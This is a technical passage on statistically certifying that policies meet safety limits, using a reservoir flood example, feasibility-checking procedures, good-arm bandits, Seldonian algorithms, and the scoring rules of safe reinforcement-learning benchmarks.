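One remedy is to fix the list of K candidates in advance and allow each an error probability of δ/K. *StepCOPS* (2026) does this when choosing among policies for language models. With 50 reservoir rules, the error probability for each would be 0.1%, and each would need 688 flood-free years instead of 299.

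The operator can also choose a rule using one set of simulated years and test it on a fresh set. The test then needs only 299 flood-free years, however many rules the operator considered. But if the chosen rule fails and the operator tests the next-best rules in turn on the same years, each additional test raises the chance that an unsafe rule passes by luck.

### Checking a list of policies in simulation

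In 2001 Barry Nelson and David Goldsman studied *comparison with a standard*, in which the analyst looks for the best alternative to an existing system but keeps the existing system if no alternative is better. *Feasibility determination* instead checks each option on a list against fixed limits. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (Zhou, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard approach that Andradóttir and Kim introduced in 2010.

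The user sets a tolerance ε around the limit. The procedure should pass policies at least ε inside the limit, called "desirable", and fail those at least ε outside it, called "unacceptable". Either verdict counts as correct for policies in between. The procedure guarantees that, with a chosen probability, all its verdicts are correct. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points on flood risk, A and B should pass, C and E should fail, and D may do either. Without a tolerance, a policy very close to the limit could require an enormous number of simulated years.

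Kim and colleagues have a version for limits on probabilities. After each simulated year, the computer also draws a dummy result that is a flood with probability exactly equal to the limit. A running score rises by 1 if only the policy floods and falls by 1 if only the dummy does. The policy passes if the score reaches −H and fails if it reaches H, where H is the smallest whole number for which

1/(1 + θᴴ) ≤ permitted error.

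The tolerance here is a ratio of odds, θ. With θ = 1.2, policies below about 0.83% should pass a 1% limit and policies above about 1.20% should fail. If the permitted error for one policy and one limit is 5%, H is 17, with these results:

| True flood probability | Average years until a verdict | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (B) | 2,100 | almost 100% |
| 0.8% (A) | 8,100 | 98% |
| 1.0% | 14,600 | 50% |
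| 1.1% | 11,500 | 16% |
| 1.5% (C) | 3,400 | 0.1% |

A policy at 1.1% breaks the 1% limit but passes about one time in six, because it lies within the tolerance. An authority that treats 1% as absolute would have to run the procedure with a stricter limit, so that the whole tolerance band is below 1%.

The procedure can check many limits using the same simulated years. Kim and colleagues prove that this never requires more than halving the permitted error, because at most two of the limits affect the error calculation. In the example, H rises from 17 to 21 whether there are two limits or twenty. An authority could use this to find the strictest test each policy passes. The proof covers only limits listed at the start. If the authority adds another after seeing the results, the method is a heuristic, although its error rates stayed within bounds in experiments.

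Zhou and colleagues save time on clear cases by running two checks with a wider tolerance, one against a stricter limit and one against a looser limit. If both checks give the same result, the procedure uses that result. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the data needed for options far from the limit but made little difference for options close to it.

### Good arms and the best arm

In a *bandit* problem, a learner finds out about several options, called arms, by trying them repeatedly. Finding the best arm is a ranking problem, whereas finding a *good arm* only requires identifying one whose average reward is at or above a threshold.

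Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, analyse how the work grows with the number of arms n. If m arms are good enough, finding one should take a number of samples proportional to n/m, since good arms are easier to come across when they are common. For the best-arm problem, "good enough" means within a chosen distance of the best. Suppose 100 of 1,000 gate rules meet the limits, but only 5 come close to the best score. Then n/m is 10 for finding a rule that passes and 200 for finding one that is nearly the best. (The actual numbers of samples also depend on how clearly the rules differ.)

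In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017), the program reports each good arm as soon as it identifies it and stops when it determines that none remain. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2026) gives a method for the easier task of finding one good arm or reporting that there are none. The method uses close to the fewest samples possible. In the reservoir example, it could return either A or B, just as a satisficer could choose either.

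### "No solution found"

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* proposes *Seldonian* algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. If alg(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns after seeing data D, and g(π) ≤ 0 means that policy π is acceptable, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in the guarantee is over the data. A given policy either meets the limit or doesn't, but an unlucky sample can lead the algorithm to return one that doesn't. Because the guarantee covers the policy the algorithm returns, the algorithm has to allow for selection effects.

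Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this to language models that should be as helpful as possible while keeping average harmfulness within a limit. They use one part of the data to produce a candidate model and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on its harmfulness. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

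A candidate chosen for its good results on the first part of the data tends to do worse on the second, so Chittepu and colleagues require a larger safety margin during training. Their guarantee is only as reliable as their measure of harmfulness, which comes from another trained model.

An algorithm can return "No solution found" even when a policy meets the limit. If it tested A for 299 years and accepted it only if there were no floods, it would return this result 91% of the time, compared with 99% for C. These results are weak evidence of which policy is better.

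The definition treats "no solution found" as a safe result, which is reasonable if the user can leave things as they are, but the reservoir operator still has to set the gates. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that reverts to the existing policy if the new one fails any test, but this is safe only if the existing policy is safe.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests whether a new policy does better than the existing one, so the data needed depend on the gap between the two. An operator running policy C, which has a flood risk of 1.5%, could apply such a test to flood risk and adopt a policy at 1.2% that still breaks the limit.

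A Seldonian algorithm can certify only the policies it returns, so it also can't control a policy that another algorithm has already trained, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out.

### How benchmarks compare algorithms that break limits

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning have to compare algorithms whose policies often break the limits. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, test eight algorithms on problems such as inventory management and power generation. Their scoring has three steps:

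1. Keep only the algorithms that are Pareto-efficient on reward and cost, where cost measures violations.
2. Rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1 on each task, and score the remaining algorithms by αR − (1 − α)C for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Name as best the algorithm that scores highest for the most values of α.

The first step assumes only that more reward and less cost are always better. It does not use the benchmark's cost limit of 25, so a cost of 5 counts as better than a cost of 20 even though both are within the limit. The other steps choose among the remaining algorithms by weighting every value of α equally and using the range of results on each task to set the exchange rate between reward and cost.

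On a task of scheduling maintenance for three compressors, the published averages give these results:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Values of α won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | −1,273 | 19.9 | 36 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 25 |
| SACLag and SACPID (tied) | −274 | 11,461 | 40 |

SACLag and SACPID are the official winners even though their cost is more than 450 times the limit and TRPOLag stays within it. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards.

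The winner can also depend on algorithms that have no chance of winning. If the test had included another algorithm with a reward of −2,000 and a cost of 11,000, the wider range of rewards would have made the others' rewards look closer together. TRPOLag would then have won for 41 values of α and the two SAC methods for 36, even though their results were unchanged.

Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's average reward is within 35% of the optimum and its average cost is below 25.

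In CRAX, the robot benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, a method can win a task only if its average cost is below 25. On the easiest version of a navigation task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 with an average cost of 25.1, and PPOLag earned 34.3 with an average cost of 24.9, so PPOLag won.

The data are too imprecise for such a fine distinction. With ten training runs per method, the 95% intervals on this task extend about 5% either side of the average, or more than one unit of cost. In a separate set of three shorter runs with the same settings, FOCOPS had an average cost of 24.8 and would have passed. The share of tasks on which a method counts as safe has the same weakness.

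Very few runs can also give false confidence. Averaged over tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks, it was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far each method exceeds the limit during training, averaged over time and divided by the limit. Using this measure to rank methods that fail assumes that time spent below the limit doesn't make up for time spent above it. The measure can also separate methods that all finish within the limit. On a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, P3O finished within the limit, with a cost of 19.3, but its average excess during training was larger than the limit itself.

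Rankings of the methods also depend on their settings. In 300-million-step runs on a block-pushing task, limiting each update to a smaller change in the policy raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which doesn't have this setting, earned 50 in its standard configuration, so it fell from first to last of the four. Researchers who try many settings and report the best result also need fresh runs to test it, for the same reason as an operator choosing among 50 gate rules.
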